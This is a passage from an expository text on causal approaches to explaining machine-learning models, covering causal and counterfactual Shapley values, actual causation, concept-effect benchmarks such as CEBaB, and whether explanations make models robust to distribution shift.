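$$F=2P^3,\qquad S=F-P^2$$

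If a model has learned the salary equation exactly, raising parental income from 0.5 to 1 with funding held fixed lowers the predicted salary by 1² − 0.5² = 0.75, which is the direct effect of parental income. When funding can respond, it rises from 0.25 to 2 and adds 1.75 to the predicted salary, which is the indirect effect through funding. The total effect is an increase of 1.

Given a causal model of the features, a causal dependence plot can show a feature's direct and total effects on any model's predictions. The causal model doesn't need to include the causes of the outcome. Loftus and colleagues prove that an ordinary partial dependence plot shows only the direct effect. Even this effect on the predictions can differ from the feature's direct effect on the outcome. They fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to data from these equations. Its predictions rose with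 parental income when funding was held fixed, although the true direct effect is negative.

### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the same idea to attribution. Interventional attribution, as Janzing and colleagues derived it, sets the model's inputs by hand and leaves the other inputs alone. Causal Shapley values imagine setting the features themselves, in the world, and letting the consequences follow:

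$$v(T)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_T=x_T)\bigr]$$

Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from season and temperature, where season affects temperature. Suppose half of all days are winter days, averaging 8 degrees below the yearly mean temperature, and half are summer days, averaging 8 degrees above it. The model ignores season and predicts 100 extra rentals for each degree above the yearly mean. For a mild winter day, 2 degrees below the mean, it predicts 200 fewer rentals than average, and the attribution has to divide this −200 between the two features.

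Before any feature is set, the expected prediction is the average, which counts as 0. Setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature by 8 degrees and the expected prediction by 800. Setting the temperature to its actual value then raises the prediction by 600, to −200. Setting the temperature first instead moves the prediction to −200, and setting the season afterwards changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives season a score of −400 and temperature a score of +200, which is positive because the day was warm for winter.

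To split a score into direct and indirect effects, Heskes and colleagues divide each step in two. Let T be the features already set, j the next one and R the rest. The contribution of j is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_{T\cup j},X_R)\mid do(x_T)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x_T,X_{R\cup j})\mid do(x_T)]}_{\text{direct}}$$

$$+\ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_{T\cup j},X_R)\mid do(x_{T\cup j})]-\mathbb{E}[f(x_{T\cup j},X_R)\mid do(x_T)]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

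The direct part is the change in the prediction from entering the value of j into the model while the remaining features keep their current distribution. The indirect part is the further change from letting those features respond. Entering "winter" doesn't change the prediction of a model that ignores season, so the direct part is 0. Letting the temperature fall in response lowers the prediction by 800. Season's average score of −400 is therefore all indirect, and temperature's +200 is all direct.

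Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already proposed a simpler use of causal knowledge. They fill in missing features by observation but discard every order in which an effect comes before its known cause. For the bicycles that leaves one order, season first, so season gets −800 and temperature +600. The name comes from giving up the symmetry rule, which requires equal credit for features that contribute equally. The methods compare as follows:

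| Attribution | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −200 |
| Observational | −400 | +200 |
| Causal | −400 | +200 |
| Asymmetric | −800 | +600 |

Causal and observational values agree here only because season causes temperature. If a common cause made the two features correlate instead, setting one would not change the other. Causal values would be 0 and −200, while observational values would still be −400 and +200. Heskes and colleagues give the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, which could correlate because of a shared genetic predisposition.

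Asymmetric Shapley values are useful even with little causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, native country and race causally precede the other eight features. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and hours worked, which the model also uses. Someone checking for discrimination would want to know this, even if the model hardly used the sex column.

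The drawback is that adding a causal arrow between two features can change their scores even when neither affects the other. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. For an output of 1, each feature gets a score of 1/4. If the user declares that one feature precedes the other, the scores become 0 and 1/2. Causal Shapley values don't change when the user adds this ordering.

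Heskes and colleagues used bicycle rental data from Washington to compare a day in October with one in December. Both days were about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Asymmetric values gave most weight to season, and causal values gave weight to both temperature and season. The team prefers the causal values because people judge what is normal by context, and 13 degrees is mild for December. This argument is psychological, and they leave it to later user studies to test whether practitioners find these explanations more useful.

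Giving features credit for indirect effects can mislead someone looking for shortcuts. For the colour model and a red circle, causal Shapley values give shape 0.1, the same as observational ones, and asymmetric values give it 0.2. The causal and asymmetric values are both correct about a change to the object that happens early enough to affect its label and colour. But the model ignores shape, and this is clear only after the scores are split into direct and indirect effects, when shape's direct part is 0. A developer looking for shortcuts should use the direct part or interventional attribution, which contains only direct effects.

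### Breakfast and diabetes

The values so far divide up a model's output. Martin and Haufe are interested in what a feature reveals about the outcome, and their cc-Shapley values (short for "causal context") use a graph that includes it. In their breakfast example, a patient has eaten C grams of carbohydrate before a blood test. With Y = 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U for random noise, the glucose reading is

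$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is independent of breakfast. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(Y=1\mid C,G)=\sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G-0.4\,C-109.3)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Consider a patient with a reading of 140 who ate 100 grams. The reading alone puts the probability of diabetes at 61%. Adding the breakfast lowers it to 2%, because a healthy person who ate that much would have an average reading of 125, and a diabetic one 165. The observational Shapley value of carbohydrate averages its contribution in the two orders:

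$$\phi(C)=\tfrac12\bigl[P(Y\mid C)-P(Y)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[P(Y\mid C,G)-P(Y\mid G)\bigr]$$

$$\phi(C)\approx\tfrac12(0.15-0.15)+\tfrac12(0.02-0.61)\approx-0.30$$

Breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes. Its negative score comes entirely from the second bracket, which holds fixed the glucose reading, a collider.

Martin and Haufe propose intervening on the context, which is the set of features already known when the feature of interest is added. They replace P(Y | C, G) with P(Y | C, do(G)), and P(Y | G) with P(Y | do(G)). Setting the glucose level directly removes the arrows into it from breakfast and diabetes. The two causes are then independent again, so both probabilities are 0.15 and the score for carbohydrate is 0.

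The method observes the feature of interest and intervenes only on the others. If it intervened on the feature of interest too, breakfast and glucose would both score 0, because neither causes diabetes in this graph, and a blood test for diabetes would appear uninformative. Observing the feature keeps the test's diagnostic value. Glucose keeps its observational score of about 0.17 because nothing in the graph causes breakfast, so intervening on breakfast is the same as observing it.

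The same correction also matters in less obvious cases. In a larger simulated example, a high body mass index got a negative observational score for diabetes because average blood sugar and glucose were colliders, but the cc-Shapley score was positive, as doctors would expect.

But a model can rely heavily on a feature that scores 0. If a model predicts diabetes as well as possible from both inputs, then with the reading at 140, changing carbohydrate intake from 60 to 100 grams lowers its output from above 90% to about 2%. The scores also don't add up to the prediction. For this patient, the model's output is 13 points below the average, yet the cc-Shapley values sum to +0.17. If another clinic recorded carbohydrate for the whole previous day instead of for breakfast, the model would fail there, and a score of 0 for carbohydrate would not have indicated this risk.

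### The missing graph

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that causal models should be at the centre of the whole field. He thinks researchers disagree about explanations because they haven't agreed on what makes one correct, and he proposes the true causal model of the system as the standard. He sorts explanations into those about the data, the model and individual decisions, and gives two typical questions for each. He offers two theorems. The first is that anyone with the true causal model can answer all six questions, because it determines what happens under observation, intervention and counterfactual change. The second is that anyone whose model is wrong in even one equation will get at least one of the six wrong.

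The second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, and he assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the questions. He replies that the theorems define an ideal, as the best possible classifier does for prediction, and that an ideal is useful even if nobody reaches it. But the theorems still don't show that a person with one question needs the whole causal model. For example, a researcher can test whether a classifier relies on a tag by pasting the tag into a radiograph, without any theory of pneumonia.

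People rarely know the causal graph that these methods need, and the methods' inventors acknowledge this. Frye and colleagues call a full causal model exceedingly rare in machine learning, where datasets can have thousands of features. Heskes and colleagues consider the requirement hardly realistic, and add that even a complete graph doesn't always make an effect computable from the data. Martin and Haufe say that finding a valid graph usually takes expert knowledge. They add that a graph needs variables with a fixed meaning, which images lack, since the same pixel may show a lung in one radiograph and a rib in another.

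One response is to require less causal information. Causal Shapley values can be computed from a rough ordering of groups of features and, for each group, whether its features correlate because they share a cause or because they influence one another. In the bicycle example, Heskes and colleagues put the long-term trend first, then season, then all the weather variables. Users of the software package *shapr* (2025) supply the same information. If this information is wrong, the scores will be wrong too, and it may not be possible to detect the mistake from the data.

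Karimi grants most of this. Algorithms that infer graphs from data assume that there are no hidden common causes, need very large samples when there are many variables, and often return several graphs that fit equally well. He would rather researchers work on that problem openly than keep inventing explanation methods that nobody can check, and he recommends partial causal models in the meantime. He also distinguishes the causal model of the world from the causal model of the trained network. Researchers can inspect the network's computations, so the missing graph is a much smaller problem for anyone who asks only what drives its output. The difficulty there is grouping billions of small operations into something a person can understand.

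### Estimating effects on the outcome without a graph

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to do without a graph supplied by the user. They generated a large number of artificial tables from causal models they had written themselves, so they knew how much setting each feature would change the outcome. They then trained a neural network to estimate these effects from the table alone. For a feature scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the effect is

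$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_i=+1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_i=-1)]$$

which they divide by the standard deviation of the outcome.

The study compared FADO with SHAP scores for a model trained to predict the outcome. In small test cases, the two differed as theory predicts. A feature that the outcome causes, like colour in the toy images, had high SHAP importance and a FADO score near 0. A feature that affected the outcome only through another feature had low SHAP importance, since the model could use the intermediate feature instead, but FADO detected its effect. Across eight kinds of simulated data, the correlation with the true effects was between 0.34 and 0.64 for SHAP and between 0.79 and 0.98 for FADO. Plain correlation with the outcome did at least as well as SHAP on all eight. These results don't count against SHAP as an account of what a model uses, because the test measured how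 well the scores matched each feature's effect on the outcome. FADO also had an advantage because it had trained on similar simulations.

FADO had more difficulty with real data. Flaxman and colleagues used a marketing trial that e-mailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited a website, and they added a column containing a noisy copy of the outcome. A standard model trained on these data had an AUC of 0.998, almost entirely because of the copied column, and SHAP correctly ranked that column as the one the model relied on most. Changing the copied column would not affect visits, but FADO estimated that it had a large effect, 1.03. FADO also estimated the effect of the e-mail at about zero, lower than the trial's result. On 124 other randomised trials, without added columns, its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results.

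The failure is partly explained by theory. When several causal models fit a table equally well, FADO returns an average of their effects, weighted by how common such models were in its training. Its results were weakest on simulations with hidden common causes and on linear ones with normally distributed noise, where the data often can't determine the direction of causation. Training on simulations still requires causal assumptions, which are made when choosing the simulations.

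Flaxman and colleagues suggest using both kinds of attribution and investigating the features for which they differ, since a model may be relying on an association that isn't causal. This is a sensible way to choose features to investigate, but many of them will be legitimate predictors, because diagnosis usually infers causes from their effects. Glucose has no effect on diabetes in Martin and Haufe's example, and fluid in the lungs is a result of pneumonia. A doctor who discarded every feature that doesn't cause the disease would lose both the blood test and the radiograph. Experiments are needed to determine whether causes of the outcome are more stable predictors.

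## Counterfactual explanations of features and concepts

An attribution divides the credit for a prediction among features, but a developer can't tell from a score of 0.4 whether the prediction would have changed without the feature. A counterfactual explanation tests this by comparing the prediction for an input with the prediction for a counterfactual example, which is a copy of the input with one feature or concept changed and the rest kept the same. The comparison is simple for a column in a table, but harder when several features could each have produced the prediction, or when the feature is something like a reviewer's opinion of the food.

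### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature is necessary for a prediction if changing it alone changes the prediction. It is sufficient if fixing it keeps the prediction the same, whatever else changes. For a model f, an input x and a feature j, with a prime marking changed values and −j standing for all the other features:

$$\text{necessary:}\quad f(x_j',x_{-j})\neq f(x)\ \text{ for some } x_j'$$

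$$\text{sufficient:}\quad f(x_j,x_{-j}')=f(x)\ \text{ for all } x_{-j}'$$

When the colour model classifies a red circle, colour is both necessary and sufficient, and shape is neither.

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia if the lungs are cloudy or if the image contains a certain hospital's token. In an image with both features, removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, because the other is still there. Each feature is therefore sufficient for the prediction, but neither is necessary. If the model predicted pneumonia only when both features were present, each would be necessary but not sufficient.

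Shapley values don't make this distinction. If each feature is present in half of all images, independently of the other, interventional attribution gives each feature 3/8 in the model that requires both, but only 1/8 in the either-or model, where the token alone can cause a false alarm.

It therefore matters whether a test adds or removes a feature. Pasting the token into images of healthy patients would reveal that the either-or model relies on it, but erasing it from images of sick patients would not. Adebayo and colleagues added the feature, pasting hospital tags into untagged radiographs.

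### Actual causes

In law, the but-for test counts A as a cause of B only if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a case that defeats this test. Two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. The forest would have burned without the first arsonist, and also without the second, yet it seems wrong to conclude that neither caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore look for dependence under altered circumstances. In slightly simplified form, a feature value is an actual cause of a prediction if:

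1. The input has that value, and the model makes that prediction.
2. Under some setting of the other variables, changing the feature changes the prediction, while leaving the feature as it is preserves the prediction.
3. No part of the cause meets the first two conditions by itself.

The token is an actual cause in the either-or model because, if the lungs were clear, the model would report pneumonia with the token and not without it. The same argument, with the token removed, shows that the cloudy lungs are also a cause. Part II of *Causes and Explanations* treats explanation separately from causation. In its account, under reasonable assumptions about what the listener already knows, each arsonist alone explains the fire if one match was enough, but not if the fire needed both.

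The full version of condition 2 also requires the prediction to stay the same when intermediate variables are returned to their actual values. This handles cases in which one potential cause produces the outcome before another can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, but his throw is not a cause because his rock never hit the bottle.

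The same thing can happen inside a model. One program might check for both cloudy lungs and the token, and report pneumonia if it finds either. Another might check for the token first and examine the lungs only if there is no token. On an image with both features, the cloudy lungs are a cause of the first program's diagnosis but not of the second's. This difference doesn't affect robustness, because the two programs give the same answer for every image.

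Halpern's modification restricts condition 2 by allowing the other variables to be held only at their actual values, so we can no longer imagine clear lungs. Under this definition, neither feature of the either-or model is a cause by itself, but the two together are, because changing both changes the prediction. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through the same case with lightning and an arsonist, and assigns each half of the joint cause a responsibility of 1/2.

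One argument for the change involves a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights when at least two switches match. Suppose the first is at 1 and the others are both at −1. The first switch seems irrelevant, and under the modified definition it is not a cause. Under the earlier definitions it is, because it would have mattered if the second switch had been at 1.

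*What caused what?* (2017) objects that the modified definition arguably gets the logic backwards. The definition counts each match as a separate cause when the fire needs both, but counts only the pair as a cause when either match would suffice. Halpern grants that the earlier versions arguably have an advantage in calling each match a cause in the second case. But those versions give the same verdict in both cases, while the modified definition distinguishes them.

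For a plain function from features to predictions, a cause under the modified definition is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when changed together. Someone looking for shortcuts can use either the modified definition or the earlier ones, because the token is part of a cause under the modified definition and a cause under the earlier ones, whereas the but-for test misses it.

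### Are highly ranked features necessary or sufficient?

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, used these ideas to test LIME and SHAP. They argue that attribution methods mostly measure how far a feature is sufficient, while counterfactual methods measure how far it is necessary. A poster by Mothilal and colleagues shows the difference on a model with two features between 0 and 1, which answers "yes" if

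$$0.45\,x_1+0.1\,x_2\ge 0.5$$

Both features equal 1, so the weighted sum is 0.55. Lowering the first feature by 0.12 changes the answer, and so does lowering the second by 0.51, so both are necessary. SHAP gives them scores of 0.69 and 0.28. DiCE, which searches for a varied set of counterfactual examples, gives them 1.00 and 0.98 when each feature's score is the share of examples in which it changed.

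The main experiment used 200 random test inputs from each of three datasets on income and credit. For each input, Mothilal and colleagues ranked the features with LIME and with SHAP. To measure necessity, they let DiCE and a simpler search change only one of the top three features, and recorded how often the search found distinct counterfactual examples. To measure sufficiency, they fixed that feature, let all the others change, and recorded how much less often the search succeeded than when every feature could change.

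On the German-Credit data, which have 20 features, no top-ranked feature had a necessity score above 50%, and many scored below 30%. Sufficiency was near 0 on both the German-Credit and income data. The LendingClub data were a partial exception because one feature dominated, the lender's grade of how likely repayment is. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual example, but with DiCE the sufficiency of top-ranked features stayed below 20% even on the LendingClub data.

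Both tests are strict. The team asked for up to eight distinct counterfactual examples per input, but a feature with only two values can supply just one. In the sufficiency test, the search looks for any combination of the other features that changes the prediction, and with 19 features free to vary, it will usually find one. A feature that preserved the prediction in 99% of random combinations could still score near 0. Higher-ranked features mostly had higher necessity scores, so the rankings were informative, but a developer can't assume that changing the top-ranked feature would change the prediction.

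A feature can matter to a model even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the output. For example, a model might use only three features and answer "yes" when at least two are present. If an input has all three, no single feature is necessary, because the other two still produce a "yes", and none is sufficient on its own. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti et al., 2025) makes the general point that each notion can miss features a model depends on, and proposes a measure that covers the range between them.

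The two families of methods can also rank features very differently. On German-Credit, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average were the top two by DiCE for 98% of inputs, partly because DiCE is designed to vary which features it changes. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that Shapley values and scores based on how often a feature changes are equivalent if the counterfactual examples meet certain conditions.

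### Counterfactual Shapley values

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, combine Shapley values with the question of what would have happened in this particular case. Start from the case as it occurred. Replace its features one at a time with the values of another, randomly drawn case, let any consequences follow, and record how far the outcome moves when the feature of interest is replaced. The counterfactual Shapley value averages these movements over all orders of replacement:

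$$\phi_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y_{z'}(u)-Y_{z',x_j'}(u)\,\bigr]$$

Here u stands for the hidden circumstances of the case, such as a patient's immunity, and Y with a subscript is the outcome after replacing the features in the subscript. The features already replaced have the values z′. The average also covers the random cases and every u compatible with what happened.

This last restriction separates counterfactual values from the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues. Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice, who had a flu shot but caught flu. In their imaginary population, 10% of people get the shot, which lowers the rate of flu from 91% to 1% and never causes flu. The shot's observational and causal Shapley values are both 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.91) = −0.81, which reflects its benefit to people in general. But Alice must be one of the few who catch flu with or without the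 shot, so it made no difference to her, and its counterfactual value is 0.

The calculation depends on knowing that the shot never causes flu. Compare that population with another one:

| Type of person | Shot never causes flu | Shot sometimes causes flu |
|---|---|---|
| Never catches flu | 9% | 8% |
| Catches it only without the shot | 90% | 91% |
| Catches it either way | 1% | 0% |
| Catches it only with the shot | 0% | 1% |

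In both populations, 91% of people would catch flu without the shot and 1% with it, so even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish the two populations. Yet in the second population the shot caused Alice's flu, and its counterfactual value is 0.9. Lee and colleagues prove that, for binary variables, observational data alone don't narrow the range of possible counterfactual Shapley values at all, so narrowing it requires experiments or causal assumptions.

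Counterfactual questions are easier to answer about a trained model than about a patient, because anyone can run the model again on a changed input. If the features are the model's own inputs and don't influence one another, no hidden circumstances affect the output, so counterfactual values equal interventional ones. Hidden circumstances can affect the output when the features are properties of an image, such as a digit and its hue, because many different images can show the same digit in the same hue.

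Lee and colleagues tested such a case with handwritten digits whose hue correlated with the digit. One classifier received the colour images, and the other received greyscale versions, so it could not use hue. Observational values were the same for both classifiers. Interventional values correctly gave hue no credit in the greyscale classifier, but wrongly gave it credit when the colour classifier recognised a zero. The zeros were white, so changing their hue would have had no effect. Only the counterfactual values were consistent with this, since their range included 0 for every image of a zero.

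In a second experiment, on photographs of faces, the team compared an ordinary detector of open mouths with one trained on data reweighted to make smiling and open mouths independent. For a smiling man with his mouth closed, only the counterfactual values were clearly positive for smiling in the ordinary detector and near 0 in the reweighted one. The researchers judged these scores against what they expected from the training, and did not measure the effect of smiling separately.

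A model can also rely on a feature whose counterfactual value is 0. If a feature lowers the outcome by 1 directly and raises it by 2 through another feature, its total effect is +1. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the direct and total effects, which is 0. Lee and colleagues suggest reporting the variance of the effects alongside their average, which would reveal the cancellation.

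### The effect of a concept

Some features don't correspond to any single part of the input. Whether a review praises the food may depend on words scattered over several sentences, so changing one word from praise to complaint leaves the others unchanged. Comparing reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticise it doesn't isolate the concept either, because diners who liked the food may also have liked the service.

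Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the effect of a concept by going back to how the text came about. A diner has an experience, which leads to opinions about the food, the service and so on, and these opinions shape the review. The causal concept effect is the change in the model's output if one opinion had been different and the rest of the experience the same. For one review,

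$$\text{effect}=f\bigl(x^{C=c'}\bigr)-f\bigl(x^{C=c}\bigr)$$

where x with C = c is the actual review and x with C = c′ is the review the same diner would have written with the other opinion. Averaging over reviews gives the effect of the concept in general.

Nobody can observe both reviews, so Abraham and colleagues had crowdworkers write the missing ones. The crowdworkers edited 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing the opinion on one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or absent while keeping everything else the same. For example, if a review praised the lobster and the decor but complained about the waiter, one edit would change the praise for the lobster to criticism. The result was 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for all four concepts and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority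 label for the edited concept matched the intended label.

These edits make it possible to compare a model with human readers. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the overall rating, and measured what happened when an opinion went from negative to positive:

| Concept | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
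| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider BERT's weighting of the concepts well aligned with people's. The order is the same, but BERT seems to give service and ambiance considerably more weight.

### Most methods lose to a simple baseline

The main purpose of CEBaB was to test methods that estimate concept effects without seeing the edited review. Abraham and colleagues compared six of them with a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired opinions and subtracts the model's outputs:

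| Method | How it estimates the effect | Information about the change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Uses a different review with the desired opinions | Old and new opinion, and predicted labels for all concepts |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model from concept labels to the output, then changes one label | Same as the baseline |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with and without the opinion | Old and new opinion |
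| TCAV | Measures sensitivity to a direction that represents the concept inside the model | None |
| ConceptSHAP | Computes Shapley values for concepts | None |
| INLP | Removes linear traces of the concept from the model's representation | None |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model whose representation lacks the concept | None |

They scored each method by the distance between its estimates and the measured effects, using one measure for the direction of the effect, one for its size and one for both. For BERT, no method beat the baseline on any measure. INLP tied with it on direction, and S-Learner was the only other method to tie with it on any measure.

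The baseline's advantage comes partly from having more information. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM were not given information about whether an opinion on the food would become negative or disappear, and INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. But the baseline does not analyze how the model processes the concept, so a useful explanation method should beat it. The results also cover only one task, and the concepts have obvious effects on the outcome. A developer investigating a subtle shortcut would probably get less reliable estimates.

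### Causal proxy models

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a second network to predict how the original model would respond to an edit. This proxy starts as a copy of the original model. It learns to reproduce the original's output on each actual review and, when given the opinion to change, the original's output on the edited review. Once trained, it needs only the actual review and the specified change to predict the effect of an edit.

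Wu and colleagues built two versions. In one, a special marker at the end of the review specifies the change. The other reserves part of its internal representation for each concept, and the researchers replace that part with the corresponding part from a review that expresses the desired opinion. They trained both versions on human edits and, separately, on a cheaper substitute for each edit, a different review with the right combination of opinions.

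For BERT, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74 on the measure that combines direction and size. Both proxies reduced this to 0.45 with human edits, and the version with the marker reached 0.63 with the substitute reviews. Adding human edits to S-Learner's training data lowered its error only from 0.74 to 0.73. The improvement therefore came mainly from training the proxy to predict responses to edits rather than from the additional text.

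Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to write the edited review, which they then gave to the model under study. When the prompt included human edits as examples, this method did almost as well as the proxies and beat the version with the internal representation on one of the four models. It did much worse when the examples were substitute reviews.

A proxy can also replace the model it explains. With human edits, the proxies predicted ratings about as well as the original models, and they explained their own predictions better than those of the originals. For GPT-2, the error of the version with the internal representation fell from 0.41 to 0.36. Using the proxy instead could make the deployed model easier to check, but it can measure a concept's effect only if someone already suspects that concept and has examples of it changing to include in the training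 data.

### Checking a language model's account of itself

Large language models can also explain their answers in words, for instance by attributing a four-star rating to the food. Such an explanation is a claim about concept effects, and edited reviews can test it. A researcher could ask a model to rate a review and name the opinions that influenced the rating, then ask it to rate versions that each change only one opinion. If changing the opinion of the service moves the rating by a star but the explanation mentions only the food, the explanation has omitted an opinion that affected the rating. Another language model could write the edits, but people would need to check that each edit changed only the intended opinion, as the crowdworkers did for CEBaB. If the model's answers vary from run to run, each version also needs several ratings.

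An explanation can be true despite a mismatch. Suppose a model gives two stars whenever the food or the service is bad, and a review complains about both. If the model attributes its low rating to the food, an edit that improves only the food will seem to refute the explanation, because the rating stays at two stars. But the bad food is an actual cause by Halpern and Pearl's original definition. Improving the service first, and then the food, would reveal the food's effect.

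## The argument that causal explanations make models more robust

Advocates of causal explanation often expect it to improve models as well as describe them. Their argument has four premises:

1. The explanation correctly identifies the features the model relies on.
2. Someone can tell which of these features will stop predicting the outcome after a shift.
3. Someone can remove the model's reliance on those features.
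4. What remains predicts well enough that the changed model does better than the original under the shift.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations held to scientific standards would allow "causal diagnosis and repair of known failures". They add that current methods often fall short of those standards.

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, writing that "causal models are inherently explainable, robust, and require less privacy noise". They use "causal model" to mean a model whose developers built causal knowledge into it, not an ordinary model with a causal explanation attached. Their simulation of hospital readmissions only partly supports the claim about robustness. A model that used the causal graph to choose its features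 did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. However, at a hospital left out of training, it did worse than a method that had only partial causal knowledge but was trained on data from many hospitals.

### An explanation leaves the model as it was

Running a model to compute an attribution or a counterfactual doesn't change its parameters or its later predictions. Even if an explanation correctly shows that the colour model relies on colour, the model will still answer "yes" to red when red no longer indicates that answer.

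People can act on an explanation without changing the model. A hospital might decide not to use a pneumonia detector, or tell its doctors to ignore it on certain images. That could protect patients, but it wouldn't make the model more robust.

A developer can also fix a model without an explanation, for example by converting the images to greyscale and retraining if they suspect that colour is a shortcut. An explanation is useful if it reveals a feature that nobody suspected, or shows which of several suspected features the model uses.

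### When removing colour helps

Let q be the share of images in which colour agrees with the label, meaning red with "yes" or green with "no". The colour model is right on exactly those images, so its accuracy is q. Without colour, the best rule is to follow shape, which is right 75% of the time as long as the link between shape and label holds. The gain from removing colour is therefore

$$0.75-q$$

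In the training data q is 90%, and if the link between colour and label reverses, it is 10%. The last column of the table shows the best accuracy available to someone who knows q:

| Colour agrees with label | Colour rule | Shape rule | Gain from removing colour | Best rule if q is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 90% | 75% | −15 points | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | −5 points | 80% |
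| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | +25 points | 75% |
| 10% (reversed) | 10% | 75% | +65 points | 90% |

Removing colour helps only if colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time after the shift. If the shift lowers agreement from 90% to 80%, the colour model becomes less accurate, but removing colour would lower its accuracy further.

Trained networks behave much like these rules. Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks on two sets of coloured digits, in which colour agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time, and tested them on a set where it agreed 10% of the time. Accuracy was 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. Networks given greyscale versions of the digits scored 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set.

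Developers rarely know q in advance. If the link reverses with probability p and otherwise stays at 90%, the colour model's expected accuracy is 0.9 − 0.8p, which falls below 75% when p is above about 19%. A developer who thinks a reversal is less likely than that would do better on average by keeping colour.

The answer changes if the goal is to minimise error in the worst environment, as it is for Arjovsky and colleagues. An environment is a setting, such as one hospital, with its own distribution of data. By this standard, any chance of a reversal is enough reason to remove colour. According to a theorem in Fokoué's *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), if the way causal features produce the outcome never changes, a predictor using only those features has the same error in every environment, while any predictor that uses spurious features has a higher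 error in at least one. For the toy images, the guaranteed error is 25%, and the colour model does better than this whenever q is above 75%.

### How each premise can fail

An explanation can misidentify a feature even if the experiment behind it was sound. Lee, Liu and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron in the model makes it choose the Spanish masculine article. The neuron might be responding to men, or it might be responding to doctors, which would suggest a bias. Sentences like those in the training data can't show which, because every man in them is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A developer would need to test the neuron on sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

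Even a correct explanation doesn't show which features will fail. The toy images came from the graph shape → label → colour. Suppose they came instead from the reverse graph, colour → label → shape, where colour determines the label with 10% noise and the label determines shape with 25% noise. Every combination of shape, colour and label would be exactly as common as before, so training would produce the same colour model, and any explanation of it would be the same. But colour would now cause the label, and a developer who removed it as a shortcut would be left with shape, the feature more likely to fail.

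Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, ran a version of this experiment. They made two sets of coloured digits with the same overall mix of shapes, colours and labels. In one, shape was the stable feature, and in the other colour was. They then tested several methods after reversing the link between the label and the unstable feature:

| Method | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
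|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments from the data | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, given the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL, a repair method, in effect treated colour as the shortcut, so it made the model much worse when colour was the stable feature. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features whose link to the label is the same in every environment. It worked whether colour was the shortcut or the stable feature, because the researchers had specified which environment each image came from. Lin and colleagues prove that no method can identify the stable features from inputs and labels alone without some further assumption.

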